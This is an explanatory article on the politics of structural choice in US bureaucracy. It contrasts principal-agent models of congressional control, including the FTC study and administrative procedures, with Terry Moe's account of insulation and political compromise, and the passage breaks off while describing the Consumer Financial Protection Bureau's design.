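# The politics of structural choice and principal-agent models of bureaucracy

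## Principal-agent models of bureaucracy and what they assume

The politics of structural choice is a field of political science that studies how government agencies get their form: where they sit in the government, who leads and staffs them, what procedures they follow, where their money comes from and who can overrule them. A decision on any of these points is a structural choice. The name comes from Terry Moe, an American political scientist who argued around 1990 that rival coalitions jointly shape agencies, and that some of the people involved would prefer the agency to fail. Moe was responding to an older, simpler account in which elected politicians design agencies to obey them. That account rests on principal-agent models, the source of much of the field's vocabulary.

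Economists first developed principal-agent models for private relationships, such as that between shareholders and a manager. The principal delegates a task to an agent, which carries it out but has its own aims and better information. According to CORE Econ's textbook unit *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents*, the problem arises because the principal wants the agent to act in some way, or to have some attribute, that no binding contract can guarantee. Political scientists who adopted the model usually treated elected politicians as the principal and an agency as the agent. Moe (2006), in *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, described this as the common understanding of the relationship and noted that most of the analysis concerned how politicians can overcome the agency's information advantage.

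### A legislature and a regulator

Suppose a legislature wants a cleaner river. Its members agree that the level of a certain pollutant should be 20 milligrams per litre, because anything lower would cost the factories upstream too much, and their only tool is a limit on what the factories discharge. Depending on currents and temperature, the level in the water comes out either 6 above the limit or 6 below it, with equal odds. Legislators cannot tell which, but a regulator with hydrologists on its staff can.

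If the legislators write a limit of 20 into the law, the river ends up at 14 or 26, and they miss their target by 6 either way. If they let the regulator set the limit, its hydrologists can correct for the currents and hit whatever level they aim at. If the staff care more about clean water than the legislators do and aim at 16, the river ends up at 16 every time. The legislators then miss by 4 instead of 6, so they gain from delegating even though the regulator has used its knowledge for its own ends. If the staff aimed at 12, the legislators would miss by 8 and would do better to write the limit themselves.

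In this toy case, legislators gain from delegating as long as the gap between their aims and the agency's is smaller than the error they would make on their own. A legislature should therefore give more discretion to an agency whose aims are close to its own, which the literature calls the ally principle. The remaining miss of 4 is bureaucratic drift, the movement of policy away from the wishes of those who passed the law because officials follow their own.

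Principal-agent models of bureaucracy rest on two premises, both identified in *Designing Agencies*, Gersen's (2011) survey of the literature. Agencies often have different goals from politicians, and they know more. They may know more about the state of the world, as in the river example, or about the effort and technology that a policy requires. Gill's *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* gives an example from defence. A member of Congress can easily find out what a tank should cost, but has to take a Defense Department expert's word for how much security one more tank adds.

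All of that is hidden information, which can also concern the agent itself. Legislators choosing between two candidates to run the regulator may be unable to tell the zealot from the moderate, a problem economists call adverse selection. Hidden action, or moral hazard, is a different problem. Legislators cannot follow the regulator's inspectors around the factories. They see only the readings from the river, and a bad reading might come from idle inspectors or a dry summer.

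The standard remedy is to reward the agent by results and to pay for some monitoring. Suppose that skipping inspections saves the regulator effort it values at 2, and that an audit would catch it one time in four. Any penalty worth more than 8 to the regulator then makes skipping worse than inspecting. But if the penalty works, the regulator inspects, the auditors find nothing, and the legislature punishes no one, so an outsider might well conclude that the legislature was ignoring the regulator.

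### The American institutions

In the river example, a single legislature had a single target. Nearly all of this literature is about the United States, where power is more scattered.

Both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass a bill in the same form. The president can then veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Before either chamber votes on a bill, it normally goes through a committee, a group of members in charge of one subject, which can let it die. Any place in the process where someone can block a bill is a veto point. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), lists several in the House alone, among them the committees and subcommittees, the Rules Committee that schedules bills, and the Speaker. The Senate has even more because it puts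 so few limits on debate. Britain, with parliamentary government and a weak upper chamber, has very few. The more veto points a country has, the better its government can commit to a policy and the harder it is to change one.

Committees also matter after a law has passed. Some oversee the agencies in their field and can call officials to public hearings, while the appropriations committees handle the agencies' annual funding.

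Most agencies are within executive departments, each under a secretary whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at will. An independent agency is outside the departments or has some protection from presidential control (authors differ on which of the two makes an agency independent). The classic form is a commission whose members serve fixed terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive selling, opened in 1915 with five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. Its founding statute gave commissioners for-cause removal protection, which meant the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

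Departments and commissions both have a small number of political appointees above a much larger career staff. Career officials stay when presidents and their appointees leave, and have traditionally held civil service tenure, meaning legal protection from dismissal without cause and procedure. They hold much of the expertise that the model attributes to "the agency."

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

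In the first formal models of bureaucracy, the agency had the advantage over the legislature. In William Niskanen's 1971 model, an agency wants an ever larger budget, knows exactly how much the legislature would pay, and makes all-or-nothing offers. The result, as Gill summarises it, is that the budget is always too big and the agency produces too much. Observers of the regulatory commissions had reached a similar conclusion without formal models. Congress seldom held hearings on the commissions, members often knew little about what they did, and budgets and appointments passed with very little scrutiny.

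Weingast and Moran's *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983) used the FTC to test whether Congress controls what agencies decide. A plainer version of the argument, their 1982 magazine article *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, began with the point that Congress can control agencies through penalties it rarely has to impose. Appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve members' constituents. Oversight committees influence appointments long before the confirmation hearing, and their staff monitor agencies informally. Hearings and investigations are the "club behind the door", and the more effective the threat, the less often Congress has to carry it out. We would therefore expect Congress to be silent both when it controls an agency tightly and when it has no control at all. To tell the two apart, we have to see whether an agency's decisions shift when its overseers'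 preferences shift.

The FTC seemed hard to reconcile with the claim that Congress controls agencies. During the 1970s it went after television advertising aimed at children, the big oil companies, cereal makers, used-car dealers and undertakers, and by 1979 it was widely known as an agency out of control. That September senators publicly rebuked it in hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial proceedings.

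Weingast and Moran argued instead that the FTC had spent a decade doing what the Senate's consumer subcommittee wanted. Three activist senators on the subcommittee had held hearings on topics that the FTC later took up, and Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the parent committee. The 1976 election then changed the subcommittee so much that only two of its six members in 1977 had sat on it the year before, and the average length of service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7.

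Weingast and Moran measured members' preferences by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group, gives each legislator. These scores alone correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average fell from 57 to 26 and its chairman's score from 50 to 32, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the 1979 clash occurred because a new subcommittee was reversing the old one's policies, and the commission, with many cases already under way, could not change course fast enough.

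Weingast and Moran tested statistically which laws the FTC chose to enforce from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee's scores were high, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older staples such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which shields small shops from the buying power of chains. This is decent evidence that the commission tracked its overseers, but it comes from only one agency, as Weingast and Moran acknowledged. The estimates also stop just before the great turnover, so the account of the late 1970s rests on a prediction of far fewer lending cases and on narrative. The overseers were also only a handful of senators. Weingast and Moran thought that agencies reflected their committees well enough, but that the committees might reflect Congress rather badly.

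### Procedures as a means of control

Budgets, appointments and hearings all act on an agency that already exists, and using them takes politicians' time. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast 1987) starts from that demand on their time. Since elected officials cannot watch everything they have delegated, the paper adds a second kind of control to oversight, namely the procedures an agency must follow before it can decide anything.

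The basic American procedure for making rules dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (Asimow 1994) explains that an agency must announce a proposed rule, let any interested person comment in writing, give a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, publish the final version and normally wait thirty days before it takes effect. People hurt by the rule can generally challenge it in court. Lawyers had explained this procedure as a way to get accurate rules and treat people fairly, but McCubbins and colleagues saw a political use in it as well.

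In the river case, suppose the law requires the regulator to publish its draft limit and the hydrology behind it. The factories hire consultants, who work out that the regulator is aiming at 16. The factories then complain to their legislators, who step in before the limit takes effect. The legislators don't have to read any of the hydrology themselves. McCubbins and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz had called this kind of oversight a "fire alarm", as opposed to a "police patrol", because the people affected by a law monitor the regulator and politicians intervene when those people complain.

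In 1989 McCubbins, Noll and Weingast restated and extended their argument in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, which names the enacting coalition as the principal, meaning the groups, legislators and president whose joint support passed the law. In their account, several features of administrative law serve that coalition. Delay, which practising lawyers often complain about, keeps an agency from presenting politicians with a fait accompli. The burden of proof shifts influence from one group to another. A drug company had to show that its product was safe before selling it, whereas for most chemicals the government had to show danger, which left chemical makers much better off. Funding matters too, because an agency that can pay for its own research depends less on what well-organised industries choose to tell it.

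Together, such rules can "stack the deck" for the groups the coalition meant to favour. The coalition only has to know whose voice should count when the regulator decides, and to build the procedure around those people. It need not know what the right limit for the river will be in ten years. If those people's wishes later change, the agency's decisions should change with them, without a new law from Congress. McCubbins and colleagues compare this to an autopilot.

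### Four assumptions

Principal-agent models of bureaucracy usually treat the agency as a single actor. In *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, Brehm and Gates (2015) note that this hides the conflicts inside the agency. For structural choice, the models' assumptions about the principal matter more.

The models treat the principal as one actor with one aim. In the river example, the aim was the figure of 20. In the FTC study, it was a subcommittee's average score, along with the chairman's. McCubbins and colleagues allow that the members of a coalition want different things, but once they strike a bargain, it serves as their aim, and a departure from it counts as disobedience.

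These models also assume that the principal wants the agency to work. Legislators in them worry that the regulator will aim at the wrong level or skip its inspections. They may slow the regulator down, and they accept the delay in order to keep control, but they would not want it to be unable to measure the river at all.

Weingast and Moran's principal is the current subcommittee, while McCubbins and colleagues' is the coalition that passed the law, perhaps decades earlier. These amount to the same principal only if the people now in office want what the enacting coalition wanted. *Administrative Law Agonistes* (McNollgast and Rodriguez 2008) later made this point about the courts, explaining that earlier models had assumed judges would enforce the enacting Congress's bargain, although the current Congress might prefer another. In both versions, the principal guards mainly against the agency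 itself, and much less against opponents who will one day control it.

The last assumption is that the principal uses structure to control the agent. This makes the model very useful for explaining real agencies, because analysts can infer the purpose of a structure from its form. If a regulator has to wait six months and hold two rounds of comment before it can act, the model implies that whoever passed the law expected these requirements to get them more of what they wanted. The analyst then has to find the constituents who needed the delay.

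## Why an agency has no single principal

Terry Moe developed his theory in response to two established views. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2001) recounts the first, in which specialists in public administration wanted agencies to copy well-run firms, with politicians setting policy and administrators carrying it out impartially. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had added politics, but only as a relationship between an elected principal and its agent. Moe answered both views in two book chapters, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) and *The Politics of Structural Choice* (1990). Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary written by graduate students, quotes the earlier chapter's thesis that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

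### Authority that changes hands

Whoever wins office holds public authority, the legal right to make and change policy and agencies, only until they lose office. The owner of a firm, by contrast, can reorganise it and expect the new arrangement to last until they sell the firm or change their mind. A winning group can build the agency it likes, Moe wrote in a 1991 passage that de Figueiredo quotes, "but it does not own what it creates". When its opponents take office, they gain control of the agency and can legally wreck it.

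A perfectly obedient agency is a danger to the people who set it up, because it will also obey their opponents. Suppose a clean-water coalition sets up a river regulator with a target of 20 milligrams per litre, and its loyal staff aim at exactly 20. Five years later the factories' allies win office and tell the regulator to aim at 30. The staff obey, and the regulator now misses the coalition's target by 10. Zealots who aimed at 16 regardless of who held office would have missed it by only 4.

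McCubbins and colleagues had described structure as part of a bargain that benefits the members of the enacting coalition. In another 1990 article, *Political Institutions*, Moe complained that most theorists looked no further than this bargain. The factories never agreed to it, but the regulator will fine them anyway. Political institutions "are also weapons of coercion and redistribution" (quoted in Wikisum). The losers therefore have a strong interest in how the agency works and in gaining control of it later.

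### What each actor wants from structure

Moe began with interest groups because they care a great deal about details such as where an agency's lawyers sit or how long a comment period lasts. Few voters care about these details, so politicians respond to the groups, who will notice what they decide.

Even a winning group with no opponents would know less than the officials it relies on and could not write a rule for every case. Moe thought its best course was to staff the agency with professionals, whose training makes their behaviour fairly predictable, and to give them reasonable freedom. For an agency managing a river, that means hiring good hydrologists and letting them use their judgement. But whoever takes office next would inherit those hydrologists and their freedom. Political uncertainty, the prospect of losing public authority to opponents, therefore pushes the group towards rigid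 mandates and other insulating features that it would reject on technical grounds.

The losing group has a say in the agency's design because Congress has so many veto points that the winners usually have to make concessions on structure to get a law passed. Moe called this political compromise. Opponents ask for appointments that politicians can control, for chances to present evidence and appeal, and for "objective" assessments of what each decision will do. Our factories might demand a full cost study before every new limit. Moe held that opponents make these demands to obstruct the agency, and he traced such demands in the design of the workplace safety and product safety regulators. In a principal-agent model, the people who delegate want to oversee the agency, but in Moe's account the winners often resist political oversight of their own agency and the losers ask for it.

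Moe thought that most legislators did not want much control over general policy. The winning group, whose support they need, presses them to protect its victories from later political interference. If legislators keep a means of control, the group and its opponents will repeatedly ask them to use it. Serious oversight is also slow and difficult, and legislators usually have better uses for their time. They do value "particularized control", the ability to step in for a constituent by hurrying a permit along or saving a local office. They could therefore contact a regulator often without having any view on its general policy.

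Some evidence suggests that Congress's own organisation weakens its influence over agencies. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, used a survey of 2,400 federal executives to compare the influence of Congress and the White House over agency policy. Congress had less influence relative to the White House where more committees oversaw an agency. More committees give more members a chance to intervene, but they make it harder for Congress to act as a body. The survey measures officials' own judgments of who influences them. Officials could be wrong about the cause of a decision, though they are well placed to know whom they respond to.

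Presidents have different incentives. Voters hold them responsible for the performance of the whole government, and Moe argued in 1985 that this gives every modern president, of either party, reason to bring decisions into the White House and fill agencies with loyal appointees. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, adds that Moe doubted whether career staff would follow presidential direction. In the 1989 chapter, Moe argues that presidents also think of their place in history and that their national constituency makes them harder for any one group to capture. Their ideal is a coherent bureaucracy they can direct from the centre.

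Presidents do not simply pass on the wishes of the groups that back them. Moe's example is the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between unions and employers. President Reagan ignored the candidates business groups suggested and nominated members far more hostile to unions. Business was quite uncomfortable with this, according to Wikisum's notes on Moe's study of the board.

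Presidents can also shape agency structure without Congress. Howell and Lewis (2002) point out that when presidents cannot persuade Congress to build an agency they want, they often create one themselves. Even when Congress writes the law, the White House can later add its own controls, as it did at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Presidents and the Politics of Structure*, Moe and Wilson (1994) treated the presidency as an institution with its own powers and aims, and wrote that the president "is not Congress's agent".

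Moe has since revised part of this account. Howell and Moe (2023), in *The strongman presidency and the two logics of presidential power*, still hold that presidents of both parties use the administrative state to pursue power and a legacy. They add that most of the administrative state embodies progressive values, so Republican presidents have claimed increasingly extreme powers to cut it back and sabotage it. If they are right, a president can be among the people who want an agency to fail. In the 1989 chapter, Moe gave that role mainly to opposing interest groups and treated presidents as would-be managers.

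Career officials come last, because an agency has no staff to bargain over its design until it exists. Once in place, they have careers and programmes to protect, and they face the same political uncertainty as the winning group that created their agency. They become political actors themselves and want autonomy to reduce that uncertainty, whether or not the winning group wants them to have it.

The contest over structure continues after the agency is created. Opponents look for chances to add constraints, supporters defend the agency, and each president tries to steer it towards the White House's priorities. But Moe expected the initial choices to matter most. The veto points that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, so a group that holds power briefly will write as much as it can into the founding statute.

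### Where this departs from the principal-agent model

Principal-agent models assume one principal with one aim, but political compromise gives an agency several principals with conflicting aims. The regulator's statute will contain some clauses for people who want a clean river and others for factories that want the regulator to fail, and a president may later add controls that serve neither group. McCubbins and colleagues could treat a coalition's bargain as a single aim because all its members expected to gain if the agency carried it out. But the factories gain when their clauses slow the regulator down.

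The assumption that the principal wants the agency to work fails because some of the opponents who helped write the statute do not want it to. Less obviously, the assumption also fails for the winning group. Political uncertainty means that the group may later lose power, so it accepts a less effective agency in exchange for one that is better protected from its opponents.

Another assumption, that the principal guards mainly against the agency, fails because public authority changes hands, which is where Moe's argument begins. The main threat to the clean-water coalition was the next election, not its loyal staff. An agency that obeys the people now in office may therefore be working against the people who wrote its statute.

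The remaining assumption is that structure exists to help the principal control the agent. Suppose a regulator has to wait six months and hold two rounds of comment. The winners may have wanted the delay so that a future government could not quickly reverse the regulator's rules, or the losers may have wanted it so that the regulator would issue fewer rules. Moe's account allows either explanation, and to tell which is right, we have to find out who asked for the delay and what they gave in return. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. Someone determined to find insulation, obstruction or presidential control can see it in almost any odd feature of an agency, so the evidence has to come from the bargaining as well as the result.

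### The dispute over congressional dominance

Moe rejected the idea of a single principal before he developed his theory of structure. His 1985 study of the NLRB, *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation*, argued that many forces act on an agency. It criticised models that include only two parties and let influence run only one way, as Wikisum records. Two years later, in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"*, Moe examined studies that treated Congress as the party in control, among them Weingast and Moran's work on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He objected that such studies might show that legislators were content with what they got, but did not go far towards explaining why agencies behave as they do.

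The FTC's history partly supports the complaint. President Nixon chose Caspar Weinberger and Miles Kirkpatrick, the chairmen who began overhauling the commission in 1970, and they took over after scathing reports by Ralph Nader's associates and the American Bar Association. Michael Pertschuk, whose career Weingast and Moran treated as a sign of the Senate's influence, still needed President Carter to appoint him. A study that measures only a subcommittee's preferences can attribute to the subcommittee the work of presidents, chairmen and staff who wanted the same changes. The correlation between the subcommittee's scores and the commission's caseload, along with Congress's halting of several proceedings after 1979, still shows that Congress was one of the commission's principals, but not that it dominated the commission.

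Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (2003), took the objection further. A principal can normally tell its agent what to do, but Congress has no such authority over a president whom voters elect separately and who has his own constitutional duties. They also proposed an explanation for Congress's silence that the congressional dominance studies had left out. Congress may acquiesce in executive action it dislikes because reversing it would be too hard.

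### Public employees who help choose their principals

In Moe's 1989 theory, officials defend themselves once their agency exists. In *Political Control and the Power of the Agent* (2006), he argued that the literature had missed a source of officials' power besides their information advantage. Because their principals are elected, public employees can "control their own controllers" by working to elect sympathetic politicians, especially if the employees have a union.

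The evidence came from school boards, the mostly elected bodies that run local public schools in the United States and bargain with teachers over pay. In Education Next's *The Union Label on the Ballot Box*, Moe described matching the names of school employees to voting records in nine California districts. In school board elections held in odd-numbered years, when little else was on the ballot, median turnout was 9 percent of registered voters. Teachers who lived in the district where they taught were two to seven times as likely to vote as other residents.

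Moe tested whether teachers voted at high rates simply because they are educated, public-spirited people who care about schools. He compared teachers who lived and worked in the same district with teachers who lived there but worked in another, and so had no job at stake in their local election. In Claremont in 1997, 57 percent of the teachers who lived and worked in the district voted, compared with 23 percent of those who only lived there and 18 percent of all registered voters. Janitors, cafeteria workers and other employees showed a similar pattern. The comparison cannot separate employees' own interest in their jobs from their unions' efforts to get them to the polls, as Moe acknowledged, but either would support the theory.

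High turnout does not by itself let school employees choose the board. Many teachers could not vote for their own employers because they lived outside the district where they taught. The share living inside it ranged from 8 to 55 percent. Moe's example was Charter Oak, where 89 votes separated a winner from a loser in 1997 and about 108 school employees voted. At the ordinary turnout rate of 7 percent, about 18 would have voted. Their higher turnout therefore added about 90 votes, enough to cover the margin only if all of them went to the same candidate.

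Moe's stronger evidence came from 245 districts and 1,228 candidates between 1998 and 2001. Among candidates who were not already on the board, union support raised the chance of winning by about as much as being an incumbent did. Vanhuysse and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2009) replied in *Teacher's PAT?* that Moe overestimated what this electoral power achieves. The sample covered only districts whose unions were active enough to support candidates, which would make unions look stronger than they usually are. They also thought it might matter a good deal that, by Moe's own estimate, unions failed to back the incumbent in up to 46 percent of contested races. One might expect unions that choose their own bosses to be happier with them. School boards are also close to a best case for Moe, because so few other people vote. The findings make it hard to treat the principal's aims as independent of the agent,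 but they are little evidence of how far federal employees can influence who becomes president.

### Models with several principals

One reply to Moe is that a principal-agent model can have as many principals as the facts require. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan's *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (1990) and Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott's *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996) present such models. To see how they work in the river example, suppose the House and Senate both want a level of 20 and the president wants 14. Leaving aside veto overrides, overruling the regulator requires a new law that all three accept. Any level from 14 to 20 is therefore safe from being overruled, because moving it either way would hurt someone who can block the change. Staff who want 16 can have it. If they wanted 12, all three principals would agree to overrule them, so the best they could get is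 14.

This improves on the model with one legislature because it explains why an agency has more freedom when its principals disagree, and why the same agency can look tightly controlled under one government and unruly under the next. But it takes the regulator's design as given, and Moe wanted to explain that design. I see no mathematical obstacle to addressing this by adding an earlier stage in which rivals bargain over structure and one of them may prefer a regulator that cannot measure the river.

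But by that point "principal" means only someone with influence over the agency, and nothing remains of the claim that structure serves the principal's control. Saving the method this way means conceding most of Moe's substantive argument.

Moe's 2012 review of the field, *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy*, called the progress since the early models astonishing, but argued that technical questions had come to dominate and that a standard way of modelling had led researchers to neglect fundamental aspects of bureaucracy. The three-principal river model, for example, treats the House, the Senate and the president as having fixed targets, so it cannot account for employees who help to elect them. It also leaves out whether the regulator can afford hydrologists. De Figueiredo, a formal theorist, fairly objected that Moe's theory treats uncertainty and compromise as constants,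 when some groups are far more likely than others to lose power, and therefore cannot explain why agencies differ so much.

### Reputation and national security

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three federal departments between 1862 and 1928, gives officials a much larger part than Moe does. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians and organised groups let it do things they would not have chosen themselves. Agencies earn that deference by becoming known for doing well something nobody else can do, and by building support among so many different groups that no party or industry controls them. At the Department of Agriculture, the chemist Harvey Wiley spent years persuading women's clubs, doctors and journalists to support federal food regulation before Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906.

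In Moe's account, groups decide what they want before officials arrive, but Wiley was already in office when he went out to find the groups. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because Moe was explaining how agencies begin, while Carpenter's successful bureaus mostly already existed and were gaining new powers. Autonomy was also uncommon, and the Interior Department, the third in Carpenter's study, largely failed to achieve it. Whittington and Carpenter endorsed Moe's view that an agency's original structure is an incoherent compromise. But Carpenter's history does undermine the order of events in Moe's theory, since officials with a strong enough reputation can shape the coalition that later appears to be their principal.

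Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) tested the theory on the Central Intelligence Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, and found interest groups largely absent. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to see what such agencies do, and few groups have as direct a stake in them as a factory has in a pollution limit, so legislators have little to gain from working on them. Most of the bargaining took place inside the executive branch, between presidents and the departments that a new agency would threaten.

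The CIA came out of a fight over merging the armed services. President Truman cared most about the merger, which the Navy resisted, and used little of his influence on central intelligence. The military services and other departments with their own intelligence units did not want a strong central agency, and the National Security Act of 1947 created a weak one. Zegart's cases are evidence against Moe's decision to start with interest groups, at least in national security. They fit the rest of his argument rather well, because rivals who could not prevent the new agency helped design it and left it with little power over them.

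## How a winning coalition protects its agency from future governments

Opponents can weaken an agency when it is created, as the departments that feared a strong CIA did. A coalition that wants its new agency to succeed also has to worry that people who dislike the agency will later be running it. Its main defence is insulation, meaning structural features that make it harder for elected politicians to redirect an agency. Insulation reduces the coalition's own control and makes the agency less effective while the coalition is in office, and the coalition benefits only after it has lost power.

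Suppose the clean-water coalition can choose between two statutes for its river regulator. The first gives a loyal staff full discretion. As before, the regulator meets the coalition's target of 20 milligrams per litre while the coalition is in office, but it misses by 10 once the factories' allies win and aim at 30. The second statute fixes the discharge limit at 20. Nobody can then correct for currents and temperature, so the regulator misses the target by 6 every year, whoever holds office. If the coalition expects to be out of power for a share p of future years, the average yearly miss is 10p under discretion and 6 under the fixed limit, so the fixed limit is better once p is above 0.6. If the factories' allies would aim at 40, the average miss under discretion is 20p, and the fixed limit is better once p is above 0.3. A coalition should therefore insulate its agency more when it expects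 to be out of power for longer and when its opponents want something very different.

Legislators have their own reason to insulate an agency, according to an argument by Murray Horn that Moe sets out in *Power and Political Institutions*. Interest groups can offer legislators campaign contributions and other support, and legislators can create programmes in return. But legislators cannot commit the next legislature to keep a programme, and groups will offer less for a benefit that may vanish after an election. Insulating the agency makes the promise of a lasting programme more believable, and so worth more to the groups.

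### The devices

Wikisum's notes on Moe's 1989 chapter list most of the devices that American coalitions use. A detailed statute protects against the simplest threat, a new government giving the agency new orders. If the law sets the limit for the river, the regulator's new head cannot lawfully raise it. The coalition's own appointees cannot adjust it either, however much they learn. Around 1960 Congress banned food additives and colourings that cause cancer in people or animals, with no exception for tiny risks. The Food and Drug Administration later tried to approve two dyes whose cancer risks it estimated at no more than one in nine million and one in 19 billion, respectively. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not allow this.

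A coalition can protect its agency by staffing it with professionals. A new head might leave the statute alone but press the agency's hydrologists to report that a river is cleaner than it is. Hydrologists care what other hydrologists think of them and can often find work elsewhere, so they are more likely to refuse. Moe expected professionals to "act to protect their own autonomy and resist political interference." They will resist the coalition too, and in formal models the coalition weighs this loss of control over officials against the protection they provide.

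A president who cannot persuade an agency's staff can appoint loyalists above them. A winning coalition can limit this by keeping the number of political appointees small, and civil service tenure stops the loyalists from removing the staff below them. But a sympathetic president who wants the agency to move quickly will also have few appointees there to push it.

An agency inside an executive department answers to a secretary who may have no interest in its work. The coalition therefore looks for a department whose staff, clients and congressional committees already share its aims, or for a place outside the departments. Until 1970 the Department of Agriculture registered pesticides, which suited farmers and chemical makers because the department's main business was helping farmers produce more. President Nixon then moved pesticide registration to the new Environmental Protection Agency,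 under a law that let presidents reorganise agencies unless Congress objected. The protection a friendly location gives therefore depends on how hard it is to move an agency. Even a friendly department has older bureaus that compete with the new agency for money and the secretary's attention.

Court-like procedures, which Moe called judicialization, make a quick or quiet reversal difficult. The agency has to hold hearings, build a written record and defend its decisions before a judge, and a later government that wants to undo a rule must follow the same steps. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court sent the decision back to the agency because it had not given good enough reasons. But opponents of a rule can use the courts as well. In 1972 car makers stalled an earlier version of this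 one by persuading an appeals court that it described the crash-test dummy too vaguely.

New presidents can replace most agency heads on their first day. Fixed terms with for-cause removal protection make them wait, and staggered terms make them wait longer. On a five-member board with five-year terms, where one seat falls vacant each year, a president who starts with no allies on the board gets a majority only in the third year. The same rules delay the coalition when it returns to power, because it has to wait for its opponents' appointees to leave. Without removal protection, fixed terms achieve very little, because the president can create vacancies by firing appointees.

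Veto points work against the coalition when its agency depends on annual funding. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, but most agencies need Congress to pass a new funding law every year, so opponents who control one chamber can restrict an agency's money by refusing to pass one, without changing its statute. If the agency is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, or has a standing claim on some other source, opponents have to pass a law to cut its money. But the coalition also gives up its own yearly leverage over the agency, and it will need a new law if the agency's work outgrows its funding.

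### Where laws are hard to repeal

Opponents who can change the law can remove any of these protections. In the river example, let r be the chance that the factories' allies, when in office, repeal the fixed limit and aim at 30. The coalition then loses 6 in years when the limit stands and 10 in years when it has been repealed, an average of 6 + 4pr. It prefers the fixed limit only if p is above 6/(10 − 4r). This threshold is 0.6 if there is no chance of repeal, as before, 0.75 if the chance is even, and 1 if repeal is certain. If repeal is certain, a coalition that ever expects to govern again is better off without insulation.

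American lawmaking keeps r low. As Moe points out, it takes a strong coalition to create an agency, but a weaker coalition, a different one, or a few legislators who happen to be useful at the time can protect it. Even if the original coalition falls apart completely, the agency "can live forever as long as no new legislation is passed."

Moe and Caldwell (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government*, used this point to compare the American and British systems. They wrote of the United States, in a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, "Whatever is formalized will tend to endure." Because groups, legislators and presidents all know this, they fight to get their own procedures into the statute, and the agency ends up with many rules that exist mainly to protect someone's interests. In Britain, one party usually controls both the House of Commons and the executive. It can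 build an agency with fewer rules and more room to do its job well, but the next majority can rebuild or abolish that agency just as easily.

British governments therefore have to protect their policies informally. Altintas and Marin (2004), in *Design and Timing in Bureaucratic Reform in Presidential vs Parliamentary System*, mention reputation and co-optation among the means Moe and Caldwell had in mind. Reputation probably protects the Bank of England's independence. The Bank has set interest rates since 1997 under a statute that any later Commons majority could have repealed within weeks. Governments of both main parties have left the statute alone, most likely because investors would take repeal as a sign of coming inflation.

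Altintas and Marin object that the United States and Britain are not typical of presidential and parliamentary systems. Some Latin American presidents have governed largely by decree, and their successors can undo their agencies about as easily as a new British majority could. In the multi-party parliaments of south-eastern Europe, several coalition partners have to agree to any law, so agencies are harder to set up and to dismantle. This seems right, but it does little to weaken the mechanism, which depends on how many actors can block a repeal rather than on whether the country has a president.

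Altintas and Marin also predict when governments will insulate an agency. They expect a president with decree powers and a fixed term to wait until the end of that term, because insulating the agency earlier means giving up control of it for the rest of the term. They expect a party in a shaky coalition government to insulate at once, because it may lose office any month. Both predictions are hypotheses derived from theory, so they are still only plausible guesses.

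Even in the United States, some changes in law are easier than others. For most bills, 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate, but a simple majority is enough for certain budget bills and for resolutions that cancel an agency's recent rules. Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) have used both exceptions.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. The bureau writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer finance. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, but they needed three Republican votes to pass the final bill in the Senate, and they lost the House four months later.

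The coalition that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took several steps to protect it from future governments. The president would appoint a single director, with the Senate's consent, for five years, one year longer than a president's own term. The president could dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same formula that protected the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The bureau would sit inside the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose board had no power to direct it. The Federal Reserve would also send the bureau whatever sum the director judged necessary, up to 12 percent of the central bank's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Shane, in *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism*, calls the removal protection routine among independent agencies and treats the funding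 as an important reinforcement of it. The Obama administration had first proposed a five-member board. A single director could act faster, but anyone who controlled that post would control the bureau.

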